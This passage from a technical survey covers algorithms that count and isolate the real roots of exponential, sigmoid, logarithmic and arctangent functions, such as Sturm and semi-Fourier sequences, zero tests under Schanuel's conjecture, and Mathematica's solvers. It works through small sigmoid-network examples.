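where Φ(X, Y) has integer coefficients and Y occurs in it. For φ = e^(h(x)), with h an integer polynomial, Φ is h′(X)·Y. The sigmoid fits directly, with Φ = Y(1 − Y), so there is no need to rewrite it in terms of e^x first. The logarithm and arctangent do not fit, because 1/x and 1/(x² + 1) are not polynomials in x and the function.

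### Counting roots by sign changes

Suppose a neuron takes its own rescaled output, 6σ(x) − 3, as its next input. Its steady states are the roots of f(x) = 6σ(x) − 3 − x. How many roots lie between −4 and 4, and at how many of those is σ(x) above 3/4?

A Sturm sequence answers questions of this form. For a function f and a second function g, it is a finite list of continuous functions f₀, f₁, …, f_N on an interval. The roots of f₀ are the roots of f at which g is not zero, and the list has three further properties:

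- At a root of f₀, the product f₀f₁ changes from negative to positive if g > 0 there, and from positive to negative if g < 0.
- Wherever a member between the first and the last is zero, its two neighbours have opposite signs.
- The last member is never zero.

The sign-change count at a point x is the number of times the sign changes along the members' values at x, taken in order with zeros left out. As x moves to the right, this count drops by one at each root of f where g is positive and rises by one at each root where g is negative. It changes only at these roots, because when a middle member passes through zero, its neighbours have opposite signs, so the three contribute exactly one change both before and after.

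The count at the left end minus the count at the right end therefore equals the number of roots of f with g > 0 minus the number with g < 0. This difference is the Tarski query of f for g. If g is the constant 1, it is the number of roots of f.

### Building the sequence from subresultants

Let f(x) = F(x, φ(x)) and g(x) = G(x, φ(x)) for integer polynomials F and G. By the chain rule, f′(x) = F̃(x, φ(x)) with F̃ = ∂F/∂X + Φ·∂F/∂Y. The construction treats F̃G and F as polynomials in Y and divides them as in Euclid's algorithm. At a root of f, the first remainder equals f′g, whose sign shows whether the root lowers or raises the count.

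The algorithm uses subresultants, which are determinants built from the coefficients of F̃G and F, because ordinary division would produce fractions in x. Subresultants are polynomials that agree with the remainders up to factors that depend on x alone. Since these factors can change sign, the algorithm cuts the interval at their real roots and corrects the signs separately on each piece. The factors are integer polynomials, so every cut point is an algebraic number.

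For the neuron with feedback, F = 6Y − 3 − X and F̃ = 6Y(1 − Y) − 1. Dividing F̃ by F is the same as substituting Y = (X + 3)/6 into F̃, and leaves the remainder (3 − X²)/6. The sequence is therefore f and, up to a positive constant, 3 − x², with cuts at ±√3. At a cut, where 3 − x² is zero, the table gives its sign just inside the interval.

| Interval | Signs of f and 3 − x² at the left end | Signs at the right end | Drop in the count |
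|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, −√3) | +, − | −, − | 1 |
| (−√3, √3) | −, + | +, + | 1 |
| (√3, 4) | +, − | −, − | 1 |

Neither cut is itself a root, since f(√3) is about 0.37 and f(−√3) about −0.37. So there are three steady states.

For the second question, take g = 4σ(x) − 3. The remainder is now (3 − X²)(2X − 3)/18, which adds a cut at 3/2. From left to right, the four pieces contribute −1, −1, 0 and 1, so the Tarski query is −1. A query for g² gives 3, the number of roots at which g is not zero. If c₊, c₀ and c₋ are the numbers of roots with g positive, zero and negative, then

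c₊ + c₀ + c₋ = 3, c₊ − c₋ = −1 and c₊ + c₋ = 3.

Hence c₊ = 1, c₀ = 0 and c₋ = 2. The output exceeds 3/4 at one steady state, near x = 2.58. We did not need to locate this state to compute the counts.

### From root counts to a decision

A formula usually compares several functions g₁, …, g_s with zero. Its truth at a point x depends only on their signs at x, so we only need to list the feasible sign combinations, meaning those that occur somewhere in the interval.

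The algorithm finds which sign combinations of g₁, …, gₛ occur at the roots of one function f by adding the gᵢ one at a time. At each step, it extends only the combinations that occur at some root, and uses Tarski queries for products of the gᵢ and their squares to count the roots with each extended combination. If f has r roots, each added function needs at most 3r queries and a linear system with at most 3r unknowns, whereas listing every possible combination would give 3^s cases.

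To cover the whole interval, the algorithm applies this step first to the roots of each gⱼ, which yields every sign combination containing a zero, and then to the roots of the derivative of the product g₁·…·g_s. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative has a root between any two neighbouring roots of the product, so the second pass covers every gap between them. The signs at the two endpoints complete the list. The formula has a solution exactly when one of the listed combinations makes it true.

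The test inequality holds for x ≥ 2, because its right side is at least 1 and σ(x) is less than 1, so only [0, 2] remains to be checked. A violation there would be a point where f(x) = 4σ(x) − 2 − x is positive. We have F̃ = 4Y(1 − Y) − 1 = −(2Y − 1)², and dividing it by F leaves the remainder −X²/4, whose only root is 0, so the only cut is at 0.

Just to the right of 0, f has the same sign as its first nonzero derivative at 0. Since σ(0) = 1/2, exact arithmetic gives f(0) = f′(0) = f″(0) = 0 and f‴(0) = −1/2. Both members of the sequence are negative just after 0 and at 2, so f has no root between 0 and 2. Its derivative, −(2σ(x) − 1)², has no root there either. The feasible signs of f on [0, 2] are zero and negative, which proves the inequality.

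The search for a nonzero derivative must end, because the multiplicity of a root is bounded. *Zero counting for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* (2015), an earlier paper by the same three mathematicians, gives a bound. For this f the bound is 4, and the actual multiplicity is 3.

### The cost with a sign oracle

The algorithm has to determine signs such as that of f(√3). For a general φ, Barbagallo and colleagues assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns the sign of P(α, φ(α)) for any integer polynomial P and real algebraic number α at no cost. Deciding whether Ψ has a solution in a bounded interval with algebraic endpoints then takes

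O(sδ(sd + δ)^13 · log³(sd + δ) + δ(sd + δ)^4 · |Ψ|)

operations. Here s is the number of functions in the formula, d bounds the total degrees of the polynomials Gᵢ that define them, δ bounds the total degree of Φ, and |Ψ| is the length of the formula. One operation is an addition, multiplication or comparison of rational numbers, however many digits they have. The O hides a constant factor.

The exponent 13 is the sum of the exponents 4 and 9 in two worst-case bounds. The derivative of the product can have on the order of δ(sd + δ)^4 roots, which limits the number of Tarski queries for each added function, and a single query can take on the order of (sd + δ)^9 · log³(sd + δ) operations.

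With s = 2, d = 2 and δ = 2, sd + δ is 6. If we use natural logarithms and set the hidden constant to 1, the first term is about 3 × 10^11 and the second is 2,592·|Ψ|. For the sigmoid, the separate bound on oracle calls is about 1.5 billion.

These figures are upper bounds and can far exceed the actual work. For the question about steady states with output above 3/4, where s = 2, d = 1 and δ = 2, the first term is about 700 million, but three Tarski queries with at most three cuts each were enough to answer it by hand. The bound on the number of roots is also loose, allowing f up to ten roots when it has three. The formula does guarantee that the number of operations, not counting the work of determining signs, grows only polynomially with the number of functions and their degrees.

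### Replacing the oracle for exponentials

For φ = e^(h(x)), the sign of P(α, e^(h(α))) can be determined using number theory. If h(α) = 0, the calculation is purely algebraic. Otherwise, the zero test from the Hermite–Lindemann theorem determines whether the value is 0.

If it is not, the algorithm still needs a bound on how many digits to compute. The roots of P(α, Y) are algebraic numbers, and a theorem Michel Waldschmidt published in 1978 gives an explicit lower bound on the distance between an algebraic number a and e^b, for any nonzero algebraic b. Approximating e^(h(α)) more finely than this bound shows which real roots of P(α, Y) it lies between, which determines the sign. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti call a general lower bound of this kind a "root barrier".

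The resulting algorithm needs no oracle and no conjecture, and it also accepts the whole real line as its interval. Its cost is

(2dH)^(O(s^7 d^6)) + O(s^4 d^4 · |Ψ|),

where d now bounds the degree of h as well, and H bounds the absolute values of all the coefficients. The sign tests account for the jump from a polynomial to an exponential bound, since a single one can already cost (2dH)^(O(d^6)). The factor s^7 appears because the algorithm works with the product of all s functions, whose degree is up to sd and whose coefficients can be as large as a power of H that grows with s.

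In its e^x form, the test inequality involves x and (x − 2)e^x + x + 2, so s = d = H = 2. With the constant in the exponent set to 1, the first term is 8^8192, which has about 7,400 digits, whereas the calculation above used a few exact values.

The same sign test works for the sigmoid. Multiplying P(α, σ(α)) by a high enough power of 1 + e^α clears the denominators without changing the sign, which leaves a polynomial in α and e^α. An implementation could therefore keep the simpler polynomials that come from Φ = Y(1 − Y) and use the exponential only to determine signs.

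### Several variables with one exponential

The algorithm can handle formulas in n variables x₁, …, xₙ if their only exponential is e^(h(x₁, …, xₙ)) and all their quantifiers are existential. It can also decide sentences with only universal quantifiers, by deciding their negations. The algorithm sets z = h(x₁, …, xₙ) and reduces the formula to a condition on z and e^z, much as the Achatz–McCallum–Weispfenning procedure does. That procedure also allows mixed quantifiers among the inner variables, but without a bound on its running time.

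For example, suppose we want to decide whether x₁x₂ + σ(x₁ − x₂) can exceed 3/2 for inputs between 0 and 1. Let z = x₁ − x₂. For a given z, the largest possible product x₁x₂ is 1 − |z|, so the question becomes whether 1 − |z| + σ(z) > 3/2 for some z between −1 and 1. For z ≥ 0, the test inequality bounds this sum above by 3/2 − 3z/4. For z < 0, both 1 − |z| and σ(z) are smaller than at z = 0, where the sum is exactly 3/2. So the original expression cannot exceed 3/2.

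The bound for n variables is (2dH)^((sd)^(O(n))). This worst-case bound is doubly exponential in n, even though the sentence has only one kind of quantifier, because elimination can produce polynomials in z and e^z of degree (sd)^(O(n)), and the one-variable bound has a power of the degree in its exponent.

### Naming a root by its signs

The decision algorithm counts roots without identifying them. For uses that need individual roots, Barbagallo and colleagues extend the Thom encoding, which identifies a real root of a polynomial by the signs of the polynomial's derivatives at that root. For exponential polynomials, they use the signs of the successive pseudo-derivatives instead. No two roots of the same function have the same list of signs.

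Their example is (6x − 1)e^(2x) − (8x + 1)e^x − 1, whose three roots are near −3.15, −0.70 and 0.75. The signs are:

| Pseudo-derivative | Near −3.15 | Near −0.70 | Near 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12x + 4)e^x − (8x + 9) | + | − | + |
| (12x + 16)e^x − 8 | − | − | + |
| 12x + 28 | − | + | + |
| 12 | + | + | + |

The paper prints a minus sign in the top left entry, but the function is about 14.8 there.

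The signs also determine the order of the roots. To compare two roots, we find the lowest row in which their signs differ. If the row below it is positive, the function in the differing row increases between the two roots, so the root with the larger sign is further right. If the row below is negative, the order is reversed. For the first two roots, the lowest differing row is 12x + 28, which is increasing, so the root with the minus sign is on the left, which matches the decimals.

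When h has degree 1 and F has total degree d, an encoding has at most d(d + 1) signs after the initial zero, and finding the encodings of all the roots takes time (2dH)^(O(d^22)). The example needs four signs, below its bound of 12.

Arithmetic with encoded roots is harder, because the sum of two roots of exponential polynomials need not be a root of any nonzero exponential polynomial P(x, e^x). For example, 1, √2 and ln 2 are all such roots, but ln 2 + 1 and ln 2 + √2 cannot both be. If they were, e and e^√2 would both be algebraic over the field generated by √2 and ln 2, and therefore algebraically dependent. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem shows that they are algebraically independent.

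### Bisection in practice

Procedures based on bisection return intervals that contain the roots, and their published examples are small. Chen and Ge test whether a function keeps one sign on an interval. If it does not, they test its derivative, and if the derivative changes sign too, they halve the interval and repeat. In one example over (0, 3), a single halving was enough to find one root in the left half and none in the right.

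*Model Checking Quantum Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2021) uses upper bounds on the first two derivatives to discard pieces of an interval that cannot contain a root. For one exponential polynomial, the method returned the intervals [0, 25/64] and [275/64, 575/128], which isolate roots near 0.352 and 4.492. The method assumes that the function has no rational root and shares no root with its derivative. The function in the test inequality violates both conditions because it has a triple root at 0. The Sturm sequence needs no special treatment for this root.

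Bisection's running time depends on how close the function comes to zero without reaching it and on how close together its roots lie. Counting roots with a Sturm sequence avoids that dependence but takes more algebra up front, since it must compute the subresultants and all the cuts even when evaluating the function at a few points would settle the question. There is little evidence on which approach is faster for small sigmoid formulas. Barbagallo and colleagues report no implementation or timings. Barbagallo's doctoral thesis at the University of Buenos Aires, *Métodos simbólicos para sistemas de ecuaciones e inecuaciones pfaffianas sobre R* (2019), develops symbolic methods for the same class of functions, but no public implementation of the algorithm appears to exist.

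## Isolating the roots of functions built from exp and log

The procedures described so far allow one exponential with a polynomial exponent. A network with two sigmoid layers goes beyond this limit, because the exponent in the second sigmoid already contains an exponential. A small example with one input is

v(x) = σ(5σ(x) − 5/2) − σ(x),

the output of the second neuron minus the output of the first. Adam Strzeboński of Wolfram Research published a procedure that finds all the real roots of such functions, with exponentials and logarithms nested to any depth. Strzeboński (2008), in *Real root isolation for exp-log functions*, returns disjoint intervals with exactly one root in each. Formulas in one variable can then be decided by testing sample points at the roots and between them, as in the Achatz–McCallum–Weispfenning procedure. The guarantee is conditional on Schanuel's conjecture.

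### The functions and their domains

Strzeboński (2019), in *Asymptotic Solutions of Polynomial Equations with Exp-Log Coefficients*, defines the exp-log functions as the smallest set containing exp, log, the constants and the function x that is closed under addition, multiplication and composition. These operations can also express division, because 1/x = x·e^(−log(x²)) for x ≠ 0, and real powers of positive numbers, because x^r = e^(r·log x). Every sigmoid network with one input is therefore an exp-log function.

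Logarithms and reciprocals are not defined everywhere, so a program must find a function's domain before it looks for roots. The domain of log g(x) is the set where g is positive, and finding it requires isolating the roots of g. For example, log(σ(x) − 3/4) is defined only for x > ln 3. The procedure therefore works outwards from the innermost expressions. The domain always consists of finitely many open intervals, some of which may be unbounded. For a sigmoid network, it is the whole real line, because 1 + e^t is never 0.

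An exp-log function has finitely many isolated roots, but it can also be zero on a whole interval, even when its formula doesn't make this obvious. Strzeboński gives the example e^(log((x − c)²)/2) − x + c. The first term equals |x − c|, so the expression is 0 for x > c and 2(c − x) for x < c. This is 2·ReLU(c − x), except that it is undefined at x = c. A program has to detect the intervals where an expression is zero and replace it with an explicit 0 there.

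### Semi-Fourier sequences

The Fourier sequence of a polynomial is the list of its successive derivatives down to a constant. For e^x + e^(x²) the list never ends. Strzeboński's remedy is to multiply by a function without zeros before the first differentiation and after each one. Hong and Strzeboński (2017), in *Algorithm for computing Semi-Fourier sequences of expressions involving exponentiations and integrations*, use this function to illustrate the idea:

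- Multiplying e^x + e^(x²) by e^(−x) gives g₁ = 1 + e^(x² − x).
- The derivative of g₁ is (2x − 1)·e^(x² − x), and multiplying it by e^(x − x²) gives g₂ = 2x − 1.
- The derivative of g₂ is g₃ = 2.

A semi-Fourier sequence of a function f is a finite list of functions g₁, …, gₘ in which g₁ is a multiplier times f, each later function is a multiplier times the derivative of the one before it, and the derivative of gₘ is 0. The multipliers must be nonzero throughout the domain of f, so g₁ has the same roots as f, and each later function has the same roots as the derivative of the one before it.

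The last member is constant on each interval of the domain, but the constant can differ between intervals. For e^(log(x²)/2) − x, the hidden zero with c = 0, the second and last member is e^(log(x²)/2)/x − 1, which equals −2 for negative x and 0 for positive x. A zero test at one point of each interval therefore shows on which intervals the function is identically zero.

### How the algorithm chooses the multipliers

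Most choices of multipliers give a sequence that never ends. Hong and Strzeboński describe an algorithm that always finds one that ends, for a class that also contains integrals. It first lists the exponentials, reciprocals and integrals in the expression, with inner ones before outer ones. Logarithms count as integrals, since log x is an integral of 1/x. The algorithm then treats the expression as a polynomial in the outermost item on the list, with coefficients built from the earlier items. What it does next depends on the type of that item:

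- If the item is a reciprocal 1/g, the algorithm multiplies by a power of g high enough to clear the denominator. This power has no zeros in the domain, because 1/g exists there.
- If the item is an exponential E, the algorithm first divides by a power of E, so that the coefficient a₀ without E is not zero. It then finds a semi-Fourier sequence for a₀, which is a simpler expression, and applies the same multipliers to the whole polynomial. By the end of that sequence a₀ has disappeared. Every remaining term contains E, so dividing by E lowers the degree.
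- If the item is a logarithm L, its derivative no longer contains L. The algorithm uses a sequence for the leading coefficient in the same way, until the highest power of L disappears.

The proof that the recursion ends assigns each expression a pair of numbers: the position of its outermost item on the list and its degree in that item. Every recursive call lowers this pair, with position compared first and then degree. The pseudo-degree in the Achatz–McCallum–Weispfenning procedure plays the same role for a single exponential.

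For v, the list consists of e^x, 1/(1 + e^x), E = e^(5σ(x) − 5/2) and 1/(1 + E). Multiplying v by 1 + E clears the outermost reciprocal and leaves

(1 − σ(x))·E − σ(x).

The term without E is −σ(x) = −e^x/(1 + e^x). Multiplying the whole expression by (1 + e^x)·e^(−x) turns this term into the constant −1, whose derivative is 0, and gives g₁ = E·e^(−x) − 1.

The derivative of g₁ is E·e^(−x)·(5σ′(x) − 1). Dividing by E, writing σ′(x) as e^x/(1 + e^x)² and clearing the remaining denominators leaves a polynomial in e^x. Two more steps finish the sequence:

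- g₁ = e^(5σ(x) − 5/2 − x) − 1
- g₂ = −e^(2x) + 3e^x − 1
- g₃ = 3 − 2e^x
- g₄ = −2

The nested exponential has already gone from the second member.

### Sign changes as a bound on the number of roots

The procedure counts sign changes along this sequence, as in a Sturm sequence. Suppose all the multipliers are positive. Just to the left of a root of multiplicity m, the first m + 1 members alternate in sign, and just to the right they all have the same sign, so the count drops by m. At a point where only later members vanish, the count stays the same or drops by an even number. The number of roots in the interval (a, b], counted with multiplicity, therefore equals the drop in the count from a to b minus a nonnegative even number. For polynomials, this is the Budan–Fourier theorem.

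If a multiplier is negative on part of the domain, the signs of the corresponding member and all later ones must be reversed there. In one of Hong and Strzeboński's examples a multiplier contains x⁵, so the correction applies for negative x. The multipliers for v are all positive, and the signs are:

| Point | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| far to the left | + | − | + | − | 3 |
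| x = −1 | − | − | + | − | 2 |
| x = 0 | 0 | + | + | − | 1 |
| far to the right | − | − | − | − | 0 |

The count drops by exactly 1 from each row to the next. The number of roots can be less than the drop only by an even number, so v has exactly one root up to −1, one above −1 and up to 0, and one above 0. The middle root is 0, because the exponent in g₁ is 0 there.

The other two roots come from a simpler equation. The sigmoid takes each value only once, so v(x) = 0 exactly when 5σ(x) − 5/2 = x. At x = 1.776, σ(x) is about 0.8552 and the left side is about 1.776, so one root is near 1.776. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the other is near −1.776.

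### The ends of the domain

The first and last rows of the table require the signs of the members as x tends to minus or plus infinity. If the domain has a finite boundary c, substituting x = c + 1/t or x = c − 1/t moves that end to infinity. Far enough out, every exp-log function has a constant sign or is identically zero, because the exp-log functions defined near infinity form a Hardy field, by a theorem that Strzeboński cites. Every nonzero function in a Hardy field has a reciprocal that is also defined near infinity, so it cannot keep returning to zero.

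Evaluating the function at a large number is an unreliable way to find the sign. One of the test functions from the 2008 work is

e^x·(e^(1/x − e^(−x)) − e^(1/x)) + 5.

At x = 50 the two terms in the brackets differ by about 2 × 10^(−22). Ordinary floating-point arithmetic stores about 16 digits, so it computes the difference as 0 and the function as 5. The correct value is about 3.98, and the limit is 4.

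The symbolic method first finds the subexpressions that vary most rapidly. A function g varies more rapidly than f if log|f| divided by log|g| tends to 0. The method writes the most rapidly varying subexpressions in terms of a single positive quantity ω that tends to 0, and expands the function in powers of ω. The coefficient of the first term contains only functions that vary less rapidly, so the method repeats the step on that coefficient until only a constant is left. If x itself is among the most rapidly varying subexpressions, the method first replaces x with e^x.

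In the example ω is e^(−x). Since e^(−ω) = 1 − ω + ω²/2 − …, the function equals

5 − e^(1/x) + (ω/2)·e^(1/x) − ….

The first term is 5 − e^(1/x), which tends to 4 because 1/x tends to 0. The function is therefore positive near infinity.

### Splitting the intervals

Once the signs at both ends of an interval are known, its roots can be isolated by repeated halving. For polynomials, *Sturm Theory* outputs an interval if the number of sign changes drops by 1 across it, discards the interval if the number does not drop, and otherwise halves it and examines both parts. The drop in a Sturm sequence is the exact number of distinct roots, so every interval is eventually output or discarded. With a semi-Fourier sequence, the drop is only an upper bound on the number of roots and can stay at 2 or more however small the interval becomes.

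Both ways of getting stuck occur when the weights in v change. If c and c/2 replace 5 and 5/2, the sequence becomes

e^(cσ(x) − c/2 − x) − 1, −e^(2x) + (c − 2)e^x − 1, c − 2 − 2e^x, −2.

For c = 3, the third member is zero at −ln 2 ≈ −0.693, where the first is positive and the second is negative. The count drops from 3 to 1 there, so every interval around −ln 2 has a drop of 2, although the function has no root nearby. The first member is about 0.21 at that point, so interval arithmetic proves that it is positive on a short enough interval, and the program can discard that interval.

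For c = 4, the second member is −(e^x − 1)² and the third is 2 − 2e^x. The first three members vanish at 0 and the fourth does not, so every interval around 0 has a drop of 3. This time 0 is a root, with multiplicity 3, and the three roots for c = 5 have merged into it. The equation cσ(x) − c/2 = x is now 4σ(x) − 2 = x, the equality case of the test inequality. As with that inequality, no numerical bound can confirm that the value at 0 is exactly zero.

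The same difficulty arises in general, because the procedure must determine the sign of one exp-log function at a simple root of another. Suppose that several consecutive members vanish at a point p, and let gⱼ be the last of them. The next member is nonzero at p and is the derivative of gⱼ times a nonzero multiplier, so p is a simple root of gⱼ. To decide whether p is also a root of the original function, the procedure must determine the sign of g₁ at p. For c = 4, this is the sign of e^(4σ(x) − 2 − x) − 1 at the simple root 0 of 2 − 2e^x.

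### The zero test and Schanuel's conjecture

To find out whether such a sign is zero, the procedure relies on a zero test by Daniel Richardson. Such a test combines two searches: one computes more digits in order to prove that the number is not zero, and the other looks for an algebraic proof that it is. The number

2·log(√2 + √3) − log(5 + 2√6)

is a case for the second search. Squaring √2 + √3 gives 5 + 2√6, which proves that the number is exactly zero.

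The algebraic search starts from equations that define the numbers involved. For the root r of v near 1.776, clearing the denominator in 5σ(x) − 5/2 = x gives two equations:

u = e^x and (5/2 − x)·u = x + 5/2.

The second equation defines a curve in the (x, u)-plane, and (r, e^r) is a point on it. By the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, r is transcendental. As in the coprimality argument for one exponential, a polynomial with rational coefficients can vanish at this point only if it vanishes on the whole curve. We can check algebraically whether it does, and nothing so far depends on a conjecture.

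Now suppose the question also involves σ(σ(r)), which contains the exponential of σ(r). At the root, σ(r) = r/5 + 1/2. Since r is transcendental, r and σ(r) are linearly independent over the rationals, so Schanuel's conjecture implies that at least two of the numbers r, σ(r), e^r and e^(σ(r)) are algebraically independent. Both σ(r) and e^r depend algebraically on r, so under the conjecture r and e^(σ(r)) are algebraically independent. Any polynomial relation among the four numbers then follows from the equations already known, and the algebraic search can find it. The Hermite–Lindemann theorem does not give this conclusion, because σ(r) is not algebraic.

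A counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture could produce a value that is exactly zero for no algebraic reason, and then neither search would stop. The program would still not report a false root or omit a true one, because each search stops only when it finds a proof. Strzeboński notes that the known zero test relies on the conjecture for termination.

Even if the conjecture holds, it gives no bound on the number of steps the test will take. A program may therefore stop after a fixed number of digits and treat the value as zero, but its answer is then no longer guaranteed to be correct. An example from matrix computation, rather than root isolation, shows how a numerical shortcut can fail. Mathematica 12.2 gave rank 0 to a two-by-two matrix whose only nonzero entry was the logarithmic expression above plus e^(−1000). That entry is about 5 × 10^(−435), so the rank is 1.

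### The implementation and the size of the sequences

The method became part of the computer algebra system Mathematica in version 7, released in 2008. According to Wolfram's *Solve an Equation Involving Exp and Log over the Reals*, that version finds all real solutions of an equation in one variable with arbitrary compositions of exp and log. The example there is

e^x/(1 + x) − x²·log x = 0,

which has two solutions, near 1.90 and 6.25. The user does not have to supply a starting point or a search interval, as a numerical root finder would require.

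A transcendental root generally has no formula, so the system needs another exact way to write it. Mathematica 3 had introduced symbolic objects for the roots of polynomials, and Wolfram's *Mathematica 7, Johannes Kepler, and Transcendental Roots* (2008) describes how the company came to consider extending them to transcendental equations. Such an object contains the function and an approximate number precise enough to single out one root. For example, v together with 1.776 represents the root r. In a later notebook on transcendental equations, Wolfram stresses that the object stands for an exact number, which the program can evaluate to any number of digits.

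The length of the sequence gives some idea of the work involved. Hong and Strzeboński compute sequences for several functions, of which the second and third below come from the 2008 paper:

| Function | Members in the sequence |
|---|---|
| e^x·log x + e^(x²) + x | 12 |
| e^(e^(e^x))·e^(−e^(e^(x − e^(−e^x)))) − 10^5 | 23 |
| e^x·(e^(1/x − e^(−x)) − e^(1/x)) + 5 | 34 |

The sequence can be very long even when the function has few roots. The function in the last row has only one root, near 0.529. Its sequence is long because the reciprocals produce coefficients that are polynomials of degree 7 in x, and each takes several differentiations to remove. The coefficients also grow, and several intermediate ones exceed 10^12.

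The function in the second row is harder to evaluate. It has a root near x = 2.44, where the first factor is about e^100,000 and the second is almost its reciprocal. The first factor has more than 43,000 digits before the decimal point, so it is far outside the range of ordinary floating-point numbers.

The analysis at infinity can make it much faster to compute solutions. In the 2019 work, Strzeboński solved y⁵ − e^x·y − log x = 0 for y at x = 1000, computing all five solutions to 500 digits. Evaluating asymptotic formulas took 2 milliseconds, whereas computing the solutions directly took 68 milliseconds. The 2 milliseconds exclude the time needed to find the formulas, so the comparison applies to repeated evaluation. It also gives little information about the zero test, the part of root isolation whose running time is hardest to predict.

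### Two related classes

*Positive root isolation for poly-powers* (2016) gives a method for polynomials whose exponents may be real algebraic numbers, such as x^√2 − 3x + 2. The method is complete without a conjecture for functions that the paper calls simple, a property that depends on how many exponents are linearly independent. For other functions, its completeness depends on Schanuel's conjecture. The method uses the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, which states that a^b is transcendental if a and b are algebraic, a is not 0 or 1, and b is irrational. In the example, an algebraic root a would make a^√2 = 3a − 2 algebraic, so 1 is the only algebraic root. The other root, near 12.42, is transcendental. The theorem has the same role for x and x^√2 as the Hermite–Lindemann theorem has for x and e^x, but the exceptional point is 1 instead of 0.

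Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2023), in *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials*, study solutions of linear differential equations whose constant coefficients and initial values are real algebraic numbers. The solutions are sums of terms P(t)·e^(λt), where λ may be complex, so they can oscillate and have infinitely many zeros. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, it is decidable whether a solution has a zero in a bounded interval. The procedure covers the interval with circles in the complex plane and counts the zeros inside each. Non-real zeros come in conjugate pairs, so a circle centred on the real line with an odd number of zeros inside it must contain a real zero. This works only if the real zeros are simple, and the conjecture is needed to split the function into factors with that property.

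On the unbounded half-line, Chonev and colleagues can decide without any conjecture whether a solution of the differential equation has infinitely many zeros, provided the equation's order is at most 8. If the solution has finitely many, they can compute a bound beyond which there are none, and the conditional procedure can then search the remaining bounded interval. At order 9, deciding whether there are infinitely many zeros would also make it possible to compute the Lagrange constant of every real algebraic number, which measures how closely fractions can approximate it. Almost nothing is known about these constants for algebraic numbers of degree 3 or higher. Exp-log functions avoid this obstacle because they cannot oscillate forever, so only the zero test in their root isolation needs a conjecture.

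## Adding arctangent, bounded trigonometric functions and polynomial variables

Strzeboński extended root isolation from exp-log functions to functions that also contain arctangent, or sine and cosine with bounded arguments. He then used root isolation to solve systems in which one variable occurs in such functions and the others occur only in polynomials.

### Arctangent

*Real root isolation for exp–log–arctan functions* (Strzeboński, 2012) adds arctangent to the functions from which expressions can be built by addition, multiplication and composition. Arctangent is defined for every real number, so it adds no domain restrictions. Its derivative, 1/(1 + x²), contains no arctangent, so a semi-Fourier sequence can remove arctangents the same way it removes logarithms.

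The larger class allows comparisons between different kinds of activation function. For example, the curve 1/2 + (1/4)·arctan x has the same value and slope as the sigmoid at 0. To find out whether the two curves meet again for x > 0, we can use this semi-Fourier sequence:

- g₁ = σ(x) − 1/2 − (1/4)·arctan x
- g₂ = −e^(2x) + (4x² + 2)e^x − 1
- g₃ = 4x² + 8x + 2 − 2e^x
- g₄ = 8x + 8 − 2e^x
- g₅ = 8 − 2e^x
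- g₆ = −2

The multiplier for g₂, 4(1 + x²)(1 + e^x)², clears both denominators. All the multipliers are positive. At x = 0 the first three members are zero and the others are 6, 6 and −2, so there is one sign change. For large x, g₁ is positive and the rest are negative, so there is again one sign change. The count does not drop, so g₁ has no root for x > 0 and is positive there. The sigmoid therefore lies above the arctangent curve for x > 0. The test inequality gives the matching upper bound, 1/2 + x/4.

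The sign of g₁ for large x comes from its limit, 1/2 − π/8, which is about 0.107. Arctangents thus bring π and related numbers into the calculation, and the 2012 paper describes computation with such constants in detail. Some of them are zero for reasons that are not obvious, such as

4·arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239) − π/4.

Here arctan(1/5) is the angle of the complex number 5 + i, and arctan(1/239) is the angle of 239 + i. Multiplying out gives (5 + i)⁴·(239 − i) = 114,244·(1 + i), whose angle is π/4. The expression is therefore a multiple of 2π, and a rough numerical value shows that the multiple is 0. A program may not find such an identity for every constant that is zero, so, as Chen and Ge point out, the guarantee that the procedure stops still depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

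The 2012 paper also discusses the complexity of the procedure, both in general and for sparse polynomials, which have few terms for their degree. Wolfram's *Reduce*, the documentation of Mathematica's general solver, contains an extreme case:

x^1000000 − 2x^777777 + 3x^12345 + 9x^67 − 10 = 0.

A semi-Fourier sequence reaches a constant in four steps, whereas ordinary differentiation takes a million. Each step divides by a power of x to make the lowest term constant, then differentiates, which removes that term. The equation has four real roots, near −1.0000023, 0.999915, 1.0000018 and 1.0000021.

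### Why sine and cosine need bounded arguments

*Real root isolation for tame elementary functions* (Strzeboński, 2009) restricts the trigonometric functions because sin x has infinitely many roots on the whole line. It calls an elementary function tame if sine and cosine occur in it only with bounded arguments. For example, sin(σ(x)) is tame on the whole line because σ(x) stays between 0 and 1, and sin x is tame if x is restricted to a bounded interval. Restricting x is not always enough, since 1/x is unbounded on the interval from 0 to 1, and so sin(1/x) has infinitely many roots there, at 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on.

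Without such a restriction, no algorithm can exist. Laczkovich, in *Elementary functions*, recalls that Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary elementary function has a real root. Later work extended this result to much smaller classes, including one that contains only sums and products of 1, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x·sin(xⁿ)), for positive integers n.

For exp-log functions, root isolation needs a finite sequence of derivatives and a constant sign near each end of the domain. Bounded arguments make both possible for sine and cosine. Suppose we want to solve sin x = x/2 for x between 0 and π. Differentiating sin x − x/2 twice gives cos x − 1/2 and −sin x. Dividing the second derivative by sin x, which is positive on this interval, leaves the constant −1. The signs of the function, its first derivative and this constant are +, + and − just after 0, and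 all negative at π. The number of sign changes drops from 1 to 0, so there is exactly one root, near 1.895. A bounded argument crosses only finitely many multiples of π, so finitely many intervals of this kind cover the domain.

At an infinite end of the domain, a bounded exp-log argument tends to a limit instead of oscillating. For example, πσ(x) tends to π as x grows, so sin(πσ(x)) tends to 0. Since πσ(x) is below π by about πe^(−x), the sine is positive and also about πe^(−x).

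### Checking numerical roots

On a bounded region a program can also start from approximate roots and then prove that they are correct and complete. In the slides *Solving equations and inequalities using validated numeric methods*, Strzeboński describes how Mathematica's solvers do this for functions that can be differentiated in the complex plane. One of his examples is

f(x) = 3x³ + e^x − sin(cos(2x − 1)) + 1 = 0,

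where the real and imaginary parts of x both lie between −1 and 1.

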